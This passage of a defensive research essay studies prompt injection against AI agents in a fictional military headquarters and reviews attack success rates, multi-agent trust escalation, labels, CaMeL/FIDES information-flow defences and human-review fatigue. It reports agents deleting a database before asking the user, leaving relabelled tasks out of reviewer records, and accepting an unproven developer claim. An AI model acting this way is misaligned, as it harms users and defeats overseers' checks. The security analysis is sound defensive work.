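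Even at the lowest success rate, 31.7%, an attacker who made three independent attempts would have about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. Automatic review didn't noticeably help Claude Code, Codex or Qwen Code against this attack, although it had stopped the one known attack that worked on Qwen Code without review.

Most of these 2026 models refused hostile instructions that stayed at the tool rank, which is encouraging because Kao and colleagues often succeeded with instructions in README files. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the harmful code in the newer test was easy to recognise, while the planted instructions in the README study were plausible installation steps. But a model that recognised the harm at the tool rank sometimes went ahead once the instruction had a user label. In one run, a Claude Code subagent deleted a database before warning the user and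 asking whether the deletion was intended.

Hostile text can also reach the system rank, because some harnesses let users install a custom subagent with its own system prompt. In a two-stage test, the attack described above first installed a hostile subagent. The second stage began when the user made an ordinary request that the main agent would pass to that subagent. This stage succeeded in 80.3% of attempts on average. That figure excludes the installation, which succeeded between 46.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the harness. For Claude Code with automatic review, the rates were 46.2% for installation and 76.5% for the second stage. If the two are independent, the whole attack would succeed about 35% of the time.

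The 80.3% figure also applies only when the hostile system prompt referred to a harmful file without describing the harm. When the prompt stated the harm openly, the attack succeeded in 55 of the 117 combinations of objective and configuration, and Claude Code refused every time. A model may therefore refuse if an insider writes something plainly destructive into the agent's prompt, but it would have no obvious reason to refuse a preference for the ford.

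The researchers tested goals and scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and again reached all 13 objectives on each of the four routes they tried. Claude Code left the relabelled text of scheduled tasks out of the record it gave the reviewer, and Codex did the same with goals. The researchers ran those two tests without review, so the results don't show whether a reviewer with no record of the request would have blocked the action.

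These experiments show that the attack works in real products, but not how often it would work in a headquarters. They used programming agents with broad control of a computer, and the researchers adapted their attacks to the target models. Each row of the table is based on only 13 objectives. The paper also doesn't test a fix, so it can't show how much protection a better harness would provide.

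### When one agent's summary becomes another's task

A headquarters could cause the same kind of escalation by dividing work between agents. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the risk when an agent retrieves and summarises untrusted content, then forwards it to an agent with more privileges. The paper studies a chain of four agents: a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that evaluates information and an executor that acts.

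Army Cyber Command is planning an entire cyber protection team of AI agents, with roles such as network analysis, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Public descriptions don't explain how the agents give each other tasks, so the following example is an inference from the civilian tests.

Suppose the brigade adds an intelligence agent, which reads messages from local officials and sends tasks to the planning agent. The official who works for the enemy writes to the brigade again, this time recommending a route for its fuel trucks.

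| Step | Text | How the harness labels it |
|---|---|---|
| The official's message | "The bridge road floods at night. Fuel trucks should take the ford road." | Tool result, marked as untrusted |
| Intelligence agent's summary | "Fuel trucks should take the ford road at night." | The agent's own output |
| Planning agent's task | "Route tonight's fuel trucks along the ford road." | User message |
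| Record for the reviewer | "Route tonight's fuel trucks along the ford road." | Evidence of what the user wants |

Spotlighting protects only the first step. The intelligence agent reads the marked message but writes its summary in unmarked text. The summary also omits the official's name and the claim about flooding, which someone could have checked. By the third step, his advice carries the same authority as an officer's instruction. A reviewer who then checks whether the user wanted the ford road will find a record suggesting that the user did.

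The mistake in this chain is treating everything the intelligence agent sends as an order. No agent has disobeyed the hierarchy, and the intelligence agent may not have followed a hostile instruction, since passing on useful advice is its job. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes each agent in such a chain as a possible point of attack, because authority passes through all of them. The planning agent may act on what an outsider wrote even if it has no direct contact with outsiders.

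The harness could give tasks from other agents the same rank as tool results, but a model trained to ignore instructions in tool results might then ignore its assigned work. The model needs some way to recognise a valid task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that the authority at every step should trace back to a permission granted by a person, which requires labels that stay attached when a task passes from one agent to another.

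Some simpler precautions would reduce the risk. The brigade could let the intelligence agent send the planning agent only reports, so that an officer would have to write any task that follows from them. This would add to the officer's workload, and the officer would need to see the original message because the summary no longer identifies the official. The harness could also show the reviewer only the words an officer typed. The reviewer then couldn't mistake a delegated task for the officer's permission, but it would have to refer many legitimate tasks to the officer because the officer may never have mentioned them.

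Staff also need to look for mistakes made before the final action. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* measures both whether an attack has compromised the agent it targets and the action at the end of the chain. If an officer rejects the ford route because the trucks are too heavy, the brigade avoids the ambush, but the planning agent still has a false task in its context and may use it when planning the next convoy.

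Cleanup can be difficult for the same reason. Suppose the brigade discovers that the official works for the enemy, and it deletes his messages. The intelligence agent's summary remains, and the planning agent may have saved a goal to keep fuel moving along the ford road or scheduled the same route for every night that week. Unless the harness has linked each of these texts to the original message, staff will have to find them one by one, and none of them will contain the official's name.

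## Can signatures, labels and information-flow control restore the split?

The official's name was lost in that chain because each program passed on his advice without recording where it came from. Armed forces already attach such records to some of their data. A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a key, and a security label stays with a document as it moves between systems. Information-flow control uses ordinary software outside the model to read these labels and determine what each piece of text may influence.

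### What a signature proves

To sign an order, the division's software computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then uses a private key, which only the division should hold, to turn the hash into a signature. The brigade tests the signature with the matching public key, which the division can give to anyone. If

verify(public key, message, signature)

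succeeds, somebody with the division's private key signed exactly these bytes. An outsider has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, whereas a guess at the reply letter in a radio challenge succeeds one time in 26.

The commander and a clerk may both use the headquarters key, so a valid signature doesn't show that the signer had the right to order a river crossing. It also doesn't show that the bridge will hold, or that the division still controls its own computers. An enemy who recorded yesterday's signed order could resend it tomorrow, unless the signed text includes a date or serial number that the harness checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) states the general rule that authentication establishes origin, not safety or correctness, so a system shouldn't automatically trust whatever it has authenticated.

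A signature also covers only the exact bytes that were signed. When software translates an ally's signed report into English, the ally's signature no longer matches the text that the agent reads. The translation program can sign its own output along with a reference to the original, and later programs can do the same. The brigade can then trace the chain, but each new signature shows only which program handled the text, not whether it translated well.

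### Labels for secrecy

NATO has two standards for labelling data. STANAG 4774 defines a confidentiality label, which gives the security policy, classification level and any further restrictions in machine-readable form. STANAG 4778 covers binding, which ties the label to the data so that nobody can remove or alter it unnoticed, according to the software documentation *STANAG 4774 / 4778 Classification Labels*. A gateway between two networks can then read the label and release or block the document accordingly. NATO's entry for STANAG 4778, *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), covers mechanisms "of various types and strengths", so a recipient still needs to know which one the sender used.

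STANAG 4774 labels are coming into wider use. Isode (2026), a software company, writes that NATO is moving to make them mandatory, and *SDoT Labelling Service 2*, an entry in NATO's product catalogue, describes a service that creates and verifies them. In its general guidance on shared data, NATO also tells users and applications to supply metadata with everything they post. Besides the security label, this metadata includes attributes under a third standard, STANAG 5636, that help people find the data. Those attributes draw on Dublin Core, a cataloguing standard with a field for a document's creator, so they may record who wrote a text. As NATO describes them, none of the three standards records whether that author may give this brigade an order.

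There appears to be no public account of a harness that passes these labels to a language model or uses them to choose a text's role. Messier 42's *Rethinking Trust* (2025), a company's report from a NATO research meeting on generative AI, calls for provenance and identity to be "first-class controls" but mentions neither labelling standard. A search program could check a document's label, confirm that the officer has the necessary clearance, and then give the agent only the body text.

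Putting the label into the model's context would give limited protection, because an attacker could write text that looks like a label, as in the data injection attacks described earlier. Labels are more useful to ordinary software, which can read them from a fixed place and ignore imitations elsewhere.

The binding standard may be more useful than the label it was written for. NATO describes it as a general way to attach metadata to information, so allies could presumably use it to bind a different label, such as one that marks a text as an order from the division's commander to a specific brigade, valid until noon. They would first have to agree on what the label's fields mean and who may fill them in.

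### A check that doesn't depend on the model

Even a perfect label doesn't protect the system if the model can ignore it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem with memory protection in computers. Processors can mark a region of memory so that nothing stored there will ever run as a program, and other defences rely on that mark working every time. They can't rely in the same way on a language model that refuses 99% of forbidden actions, because an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. The alternative is for the harness to check every tool call against fixed rules before carrying it out.

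The best-known rules for this come from a 1977 report by K. J. Biba of the MITRE Corporation, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*. Military computing already had rules to stop secrets from flowing down to people without clearance, and Biba reversed the idea to stop unreliable information from flowing up. Every program and document has an integrity level. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) states that, under Biba's two rules, a program may not read anything below its own level or write to anything above it.

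Applied strictly, the first rule would stop the brigade's agent from reading intercepts at all. Under a gentler version, the low-water-mark rule, the agent may read anything but falls to the level of the lowest thing it has read:

new level = min(current level, level of the text).

Suppose the brigade gives the division's orders level 3, the ally's tracks level 2, messages from local officials level 1 and enemy intercepts level 0. The agent needs at least level 2 to issue tasking, which here means sending a request to another staff section.

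| Time | Text the agent reads | Level of the text | Agent's level afterwards | May it issue tasking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Order from division | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 08:05 | Ally's track | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 08:10 | The enemy colonel's order | 0 | 0 | No |
| 08:15 | New order from division | 3 | 0 | No |

The agent loses its right to issue tasking at 08:10, whether or not the colonel's words influenced it, because the harness has no way to check what happened inside the model. Five minutes later, the division's new order doesn't restore the agent's level, because the intercept is still in the context. The agent can tell the officer about the new order but can't act on it.

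An agent that reads widely would spend most of its time in this state. If 5% of the texts it reads are at level 0 and they arrive at random, the chance that it has read no level 0 text is about 36% after 20 texts (0.95^20) and about 8% after 50. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the same problem in current systems, where the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive.

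The harness could restore the level by starting a fresh context for each job, as long as anything copied from the old context kept its old label. A person could also endorse a text, which means accepting untrusted data as trusted for one stated purpose. An officer might endorse the colonel's order as a reason to send a drone to the ford, but not to send a battalion.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of integrity label that is the set of everyone who might have written a text, rather than a level in a single ranking. Combining two texts merges their sets. This offers a way round the earlier problem of two flights that each command one air sector. The rule for the northern sector could require that only the northern flight had contributed to an instruction, and the southern sector could have a different rule. The harness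 would still need to know which flight held the sector at that moment.

### CaMeL: planning without reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the part of the agent that makes decisions from reading untrusted text. It follows a pattern suggested by the programmer Simon Willison, with two models instead of one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to do the job. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material whenever the program asks it to. If the officer asks for a summary of the intercepts about the northern bridge and wants it sent to the engineers, the program might be:

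```
messages = search_intercepts("northern bridge")
summary = reading_model("Summarise these", messages)
send_request(to="engineers", text=summary)
```

The planning model finishes its work before the system opens any intercept. The colonel's words can change the summary, but they can't add a fourth line to the program or change the recipient in the third. If the program contains a choice, such as sending one message if the bridge is clear and another if it isn't, hostile text may still determine which branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the general property control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only the paths that trusted instructions laid out.

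The software that runs the program also keeps a label on each value. Here the recipient came from the officer and the text came from the enemy. Before the last line runs, a policy can check that the recipient came from a trusted source while allowing text from an untrusted one. The agent avoids the low-water-mark problem because the planner never reads the intercept, and one value's label doesn't lower the labels on the rest.

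*SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when not under attack. The paper's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attacks because the benchmark's original ones no longer worked on a recent model, even without a defence. The new attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against the undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove planted instructions, 7.5% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. Many offices would choose the filter on those figures, although it gives no guarantee against an attacker who adapts.

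Most of CaMeL's protection in one set of tests came from its policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the policies switched off, even though the planning model still read no untrusted data. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

One of the tasks in that study asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model couldn't know what the file would contain, so it wrote a program that would carry out any instruction it found there, with a line for each tool. An attacker who could edit the file could then use any of the tools. An officer's request to carry out the division's latest order would create the same risk. In a similar case in CaMeL's original evaluation, the user let a document direct a payment, and CaMeL's designers did not count this among the attacks it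 was meant to stop. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats such cases as a limit of information-flow defences in general. Labels can show that an instruction came from the document, but the user has already told the agent to follow the document.

CaMeL also protects only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: one that took the user's request, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, but hostile text in the database contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The first two agents handled that text as data. However, the first agent put the summary into its request to the third, whose planning model treated the request as its user's words and sent the copy. The failure resembles the promotion of a stranger's text described earlier, except that each agent had a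 strong defence and followed its own rules.

The repair gave agents two channels for talking to each other, one for trusted instructions and one for data, and kept labels attached when data passed between agents. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the repair. The repair added little in that test because separate CaMeLs already stopped nearly every attack, so the three-agent attack shows that such a failure is possible but not that it is common. Agents completed fewer tasks with the repair, though the drop was modest for the strongest of the five models tested.

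### FIDES: hiding what would lower the level

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. The harness tracks the context's level by the low-water-mark rule. When a tool returns something that would lower the level, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. For example, the model might see an email's trusted arrival time and a placeholder for its untrusted body.

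Sometimes the next step depends on what the hidden text contains. FIDES can then have a second model, which has no tools, read the text and give a restricted answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. For example, if an officer orders a bridge survey to be requested if the enemy leaves the northern bridge, the agent only needs to know whether the intercepts report that the enemy has left. A policy can allow the agent to act on a yes-or-no answer because the enemy controls just one bit, which is too little to carry a command. However, the answer can still be false, and one bit may be all the enemy wants to control. The enemy's control also grows with each question, since ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 combinations.

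In FIDES, Costa and colleagues give each label a secrecy part and an integrity part. NATO's confidentiality labels could probably supply the secrecy part. If countries A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. The integrity part would have to come from a different source, because a confidentiality label has no field for it.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies, and 21 succeeded against FIDES without policies. With the policies on, none succeeded. The next table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. The agent in the middle row is close to a pure low-water-mark agent, since everything it reads affects its level.

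| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the policies cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered about eight of the lost percentage points. FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent under policies roughly doubled with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Many of the remaining failures were intentional. Banking tasks often told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file removed the agent's permission to make a payment.

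Both designs also use more computing power. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted them to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The CaMeL version had a token overhead of 1.88 times and the FIDES version 29.6 times, because FIDES sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step. A headquarters with a few computers in the back of a vehicle might not have enough computing power to run the FIDES version.

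### Where the labels in these tests came from

AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues had to add their own. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This was a sensible way to get a clean comparison, but no attack could then arrive in a field with the wrong label. Their result of zero shows that the software enforces correct labels. In the earlier formula for the overall success rate, enforcement can reduce *v*, the success rate for correctly marked attacks, to zero, but it does not change *m*, the share of hostile messages that the harness mislabels.

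Someone has to decide on the labels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that some systems, including CaMeL, rely on end users to know which tools and agents to trust, and calls this a strong assumption. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a browser usually loads a script from an explicit address, whereas the source of an instruction to an agent is hard to establish.

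Signatures and labels work best against a spoofed sender. If an outsider without a key poses as the division, the signature fails, the harness gives the message the lowest label, and no wording in the message can raise it. Signatures and labels also make the attack harder for the town hall official who hid a false reconnaissance report inside his own message. The reading model may attribute the report to the reconnaissance troop, but the software still labels the result with the town hall's name. A rule that only military sources may move tank symbols would then block the update.

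That works while the agent handles one message at a time. When an officer asks for all of the day's sightings, the reading model combines 40 messages into one list, and the list takes the label of the least trusted one. The official still can't make the agent put tanks at the bridge, but he can stop it from updating the map. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can get lost when models paraphrase and merge what they read, but that treating everything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the only version of CaMeL that stopped every forgery followed this stricter rule and completed about a third of its harmless tasks.

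A compromised ally passes every check described so far. The signature is valid, the label correctly names the ally, and any rule that lets the ally's tracks move symbols will let a false track move one. The brigade could lower the ally's trust level, but it would lose the accurate tracks too, and it would have to suspect the ally first. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) suggests requiring two independent sources, on separate authenticated channels or from separate organisations, before stored information gains any authority. A second ally that relays the first one's track would satisfy a rule that required only separate channels.

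Sensor text is likely to be mislabeled, because its label lists the drone but not whoever painted the sign in the picture. Under the set-of-writers scheme, a caption's label should list the drone, the captioning model and anyone who can put something in front of the camera, which would make nearly every caption untrusted. The brigade could still let captions move symbols but not cause any tasking. The captions could still be false, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that altered pixels could mislead its agents even when a second model checked the first one's reading of the image.

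These systems are not designed to protect against insiders. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If an administrator adds a line preferring the ford, CaMeL's planning model will treat it as a trusted instruction and may write it into every program. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes letting text that outsiders can edit inform an action but never authorise one. This rule also depends on the record of approvals being correct, so an insider who can mark a change as approved can get it through the check.

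### What would count as secure?

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that these systems need a common standard, and compare an agent to a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. A compiler is correct if the machine does what the code prescribes. An agent would have intent-to-execution integrity if what it did faithfully reflected what the user wanted. They break this into four conditions:

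- *Instruction integrity*: every action traces back to an authenticated user, or to a text that the user told the agent to follow.
- *Data flow integrity*: values reach only the places that their sources permit.
- *Judgment integrity*: hostile text doesn't distort the agent's assessments.
- *Tool integrity*: each tool does what its description promises and nothing else.

They credit CaMeL with fully enforcing the first two and neither of the others. No defence they examined achieved all four.

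Judgment integrity is the hardest because the agent often has to read the untrusted text in order to judge it. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the material the agent must read and *J* its conclusion. An attacker adds some text δ that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a claim in a research paper that leading experts admire it. The condition is

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

so the conclusion stays the same with or without the addition. Qu and colleagues know of no technique that guarantees this.

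Even the full standard may be too weak for a headquarters, because it covers only additions that a correct reasoner would disregard. A careful officer who had only a false report of tanks at the northern bridge would take it seriously, so an agent could meet all four conditions and still send the brigade to the ford on the word of a compromised ally. The scoring of the FIDES tests has a related gap. When Costa and colleagues checked the benchmark's results by hand, they didn't count attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking a secret. An attack that only altered an intelligence summary would fall into that group.

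### The case for limiting the damage

Defenders of these systems can accept most of this. Costa and colleagues claim only that their secrecy rule limits what a successful injection can do, not that it prevents injection. Xiang and colleagues similarly aim to make easy attacks on general-purpose agents fail and force a determined attacker to work harder. They point out that people still employ human assistants, who also fall for phishing emails.

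In the case of the compromised ally, an enemy who controls the track feed might, without enforcement, get the agent to move symbols, send trucks to the ford, or save a false note in its memory. If the harness lets the ally's data influence only the symbols, the enemy can still get the agent to move them but not to do the other two. The labels don't help detect the false track, but they keep it from directly affecting the trucks.

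Labels would also make it much easier to clean up everything derived from the town hall official's messages, because the resulting summaries and tasks don't include his name. CaMeL records which values each value depends on. If the harness kept such records for stored notes and tasks as well, staff could search for all the material derived from his messages and review it.

This reply is strong when the enemy wants the agent to act, but weaker when the aim is to make the staff believe something. False tanks on the map may be enough to make an officer order the brigade to the ford.

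### When the plan has to change

A more practical objection is that agents can't always decide what to do before they read. On AgentDyn, where every task calls for a change of plan, CaMeL completed none. Xiang and colleagues apply the same objection to policies, using CaMeL's rule for sending money in AgentDojo as an example. The rule requires that the recipient come from the user and be allowed to see the payment details. It blocks a harmless request to pay a bill whose account details are in an email. The rule also doesn't restrict where the amount comes from, so if the user asks the agent to pay a friend back for flowers and a hostile web page inflates the price, it permits the inflated payment.

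Writing more branches into the original plan doesn't fully solve this, because nobody can list every surprise in advance, and an attacker who supplies the surprise can choose the branch. Xiang and colleagues would therefore let untrusted data change the plan and concentrate on telling good changes from bad ones. In one proposal, the model repeats every instruction it intends to follow, and ordinary software looks for those words in the trusted and untrusted parts of the context and applies a rule to each source. In another, the agent predicts, before it opens a source, whether that source should contain instructions, as a division order should but an intercept should not. Neither proposal comes with test results, and matching words would work poorly if the model translated or paraphrased an instruction.

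The brigade could combine this with the restricted answers that FIDES uses. The brigade's harness might let a signed order from the division change the time of a planned crossing, through a field that accepts only times in five-minute steps. The field has 288 possible values, about eight bits, so nobody could use it to send the agent a command or a new destination. An enemy that had taken over the division's computers could still choose when the brigade arrived at the bridge.

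## What should an agent do when it cannot tell who is speaking?

Suppose the fictional brigade's agent receives an order to cross the northern bridge an hour early. Interference has damaged the message and its signature no longer matches, so the harness can't verify whether the division sent it. The agent's rules must still specify what it does. The best choice depends on how likely the order is to be genuine and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

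### How sure does the agent need to be?

Let *p* be the probability that the order is genuine, *B* the benefit of obeying a genuine order and *H* the harm of obeying a false one. On average, obeying is worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

If doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should obey when

*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

Rerouting fuel trucks on a false order might do four times as much harm as rerouting them on a genuine order would do good. With *H* = 4*B*, the threshold is 0.80. Crossing the river into an ambush would be far worse, and with *H* = 99*B* the threshold is 0.99. If an order is 90% likely to be genuine, the agent should therefore redirect the trucks but not start the crossing.

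Ignoring a genuine order can also do harm beyond the missed benefit. Another brigade may already be attacking on the far bank and counting on support. If *L* is that additional loss, doing nothing is worth −*pL*, and the threshold falls to

*H*/(*B* + *L* + *H*).

With *L* = 3*B*, the threshold for the trucks drops from 0.80 to 0.50, but the threshold for the crossing drops only from 0.99 to 0.96. *L* would have to reach 98*B* to lower the crossing's threshold to 0.50. The loss could be that large if the other brigade would be cut off. Rejecting every doubtful order leaves *L* out of the decision.

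The agent may also be able to check whether an order is genuine before acting. Suppose the check is always right, but the delay reduces the benefit of obeying a genuine order by *D*. Checking is better than obeying immediately when *p* < *H*/(*H* + *D*), and better than ignoring the order when *D* < *B* + *L*. If the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, the agent should check any order about the trucks that is less than 98% likely to be genuine. If it reduces the benefit by half, the threshold falls to 89%.

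### Where would the probability come from?

Marking messages as trusted or untrusted sorts them into two groups but doesn't give *p*. The share of genuine messages in the trusted group could be 60% or 99.9%.

The brigade could estimate *p* from its records. To be 95% confident that more than 80% of the orders on a channel are genuine, it would need to have checked 14 in a row without finding a forgery. If only 80% were genuine, the chance of that would be 0.8^14, or about 4%. To be 95% confident that more than 99% are genuine, it would need to have checked 299. Even a perfect record could mislead, because an enemy can wait until the crossing to send its first forgery.

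Programs that detect prompt injection produce a score that looks like a probability. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could act on such scores, using 47,611 examples. It treated missing an attack as 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless input, which implies accepting an input only if the probability that it is harmless is at least about 0.99. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the detectors had to refer more than 91.8% of inputs to a second model, and the combined system still blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs. A headquarters would get different figures, because the second model's settings were deliberately cautious and 88% of the examples were attacks.

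In Biswas's *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the type, and on average gave the attacks they missed at least a 99% chance of being harmless. The usual measure of whether scores match real frequencies can hide this, because harmless inputs dominate it. One detector's error was 0.06 overall but 0.91 on attacks alone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent refer a decision to a person when the agent's confidence drops. That wouldn't help if the agent were as confident in its mistakes as these detectors were.

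A forged order to cross at eleven may also contain no injected instruction for a detector to find, so the agent would need to judge the source. The evidence that models can do this is mixed. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models the same information either as something they had learned or as something that "someone said". In 13 of 15 setups, hearsay moved their estimates 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less. Discounting hearsay is reasonable, but the test had no correct answer for how large the discount should be. Jhang also cites a large study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which models were close to chance at recognising reliable sources.

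Giving models accurate reliability figures for their sources might help. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a system that weighted statements by the true reliability of their sources scored 100 on invented conflicts between statements, compared with 74.3 for one that accepted the latest statement. Weighting by confidence failed when the most confident statements were wrong, as they might be if an enemy had taken over a trusted ally. No public test appears to measure how accurately a model estimates the probability that a military order is genuine. Until one does, staff would probably do better to set rough values of *p* for each channel themselves.

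### Confirming by another route

The brigade could telephone the division or ask a liaison officer to confirm the crossing. This helps only if an enemy who forged the order can't also control the answer, so the confirmation should use different keys and networks from the order, and preferably different operators. Staff should take the telephone number from their own records, since a forger could include a false one in the message. If they read the order back on the original channel, an enemy could confirm its own forgery.

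The agent must also recognise when a second message only repeats the first. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to estimate probabilities from reports. Although the text identified them as relays, eight relayed copies of one observation shifted the models' log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), by about 1 on average, enough to turn 80% into 92%. Training the models to treat relays and new observations differently cut the shift to about 0.1, enough to turn 80% into 82%.

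Some models will invent a test of identity. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), a user claimed to be one of a model's developers. All five models rejected the bare claim. When the user asked to be tested, Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, graded the answers and accepted the claim, although the user had supplied no credentials. Claude refused to set a test, and ChatGPT set one but maintained that it couldn't prove identity. These were single staged conversations, so they show that the mistake can happen but not how often. In a headquarters, only the harness or an operator using challenge and reply should be able to mark a sender as authenticated.

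Confirmation also takes staff time at both ends. If three brigades each query eight orders an hour and each call takes five minutes, the division needs two people answering calls full time. Jamming or radio silence may make the call impossible. There appears to be no public measurement of how well second-channel checks work for military agents.

Freestone recommends back briefing, in which the agent paraphrases what it thinks the commander wants and the commander corrects it. He treats this as a minimum safeguard for agents that plan or schedule, though it slows them down and may lead them to reject legitimate requests. A back brief alone checks the meaning of an order rather than its source. If the brigade gave its back brief to the division over a separate line, one call could check both meaning and source.

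### Starting with what the brigade can undo

While it waits for an answer, the agent could draft the new order, warn the engineers and find out which trucks have enough fuel. These steps achieve less than a crossing but do much less harm if the order is false. If the harm is a quarter of the benefit, the threshold is 0.20, so the agent could begin preparing even if the order is probably a forgery.

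*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. The software blocks safe actions if the categories are too broad, and categories that are too narrow are burdensome to keep up to date. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests telling the person asked to approve an action whether it is reversible.

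Reversibility is harder to judge in war than in software, where a program can restore a deleted file. A brigade can't take back a radio warning that the enemy has overheard, and engineers gathering at a bridge may reveal the plan. Some orders, such as a fire mission, allow little useful preparation before the irreversible step.

Steps that each look harmless can also add up to a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hostile text leads it to copy the full invoices into a file, and it later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless. The brigade's agent could similarly move engineers, fuel and guards away from the ford one at a time until nobody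 was left there.

### What a human reviewer catches

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject agents' requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four displays. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to an order that is 80% likely to be genuine. It assumes that officers would approve false orders as often as the volunteers approved unsafe requests, and genuine orders as often as the volunteers approved safe ones.

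| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Chance that an approved order is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 87% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 89% |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 92% |
| Same facts, arranged to show the outcome | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 93% |

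Approval on any of these displays would be enough for the fuel trucks, but not for the crossing, which has a threshold of 0.99. Better evidence helped but doubled the time per decision. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two rows could be due to chance.

Reviewers may do much worse after many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent, and one approval request in each session contained a plainly dangerous command. Testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If a reviewer caught only 5% of fake orders, approval would raise the chance that an order is genuine only from 80% to 81%, even if the reviewer never rejected a real one.

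Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught 89% of the same commands. However, the company was using the study to support a change to its product, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In its usage data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that their attention is better spent on plans. An officer might therefore be more useful reviewing the whole crossing plan than each message that carries it out.

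More review can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 decisions and then gets steadily worse. When the system referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people.

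Officers could reduce the load by setting rules in advance, but only if the rules allow or block actions without asking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared standing rules with case-by-case approval in a study of 113 people. Those who set rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond their instructions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved most of the unwanted actions when the system asked.

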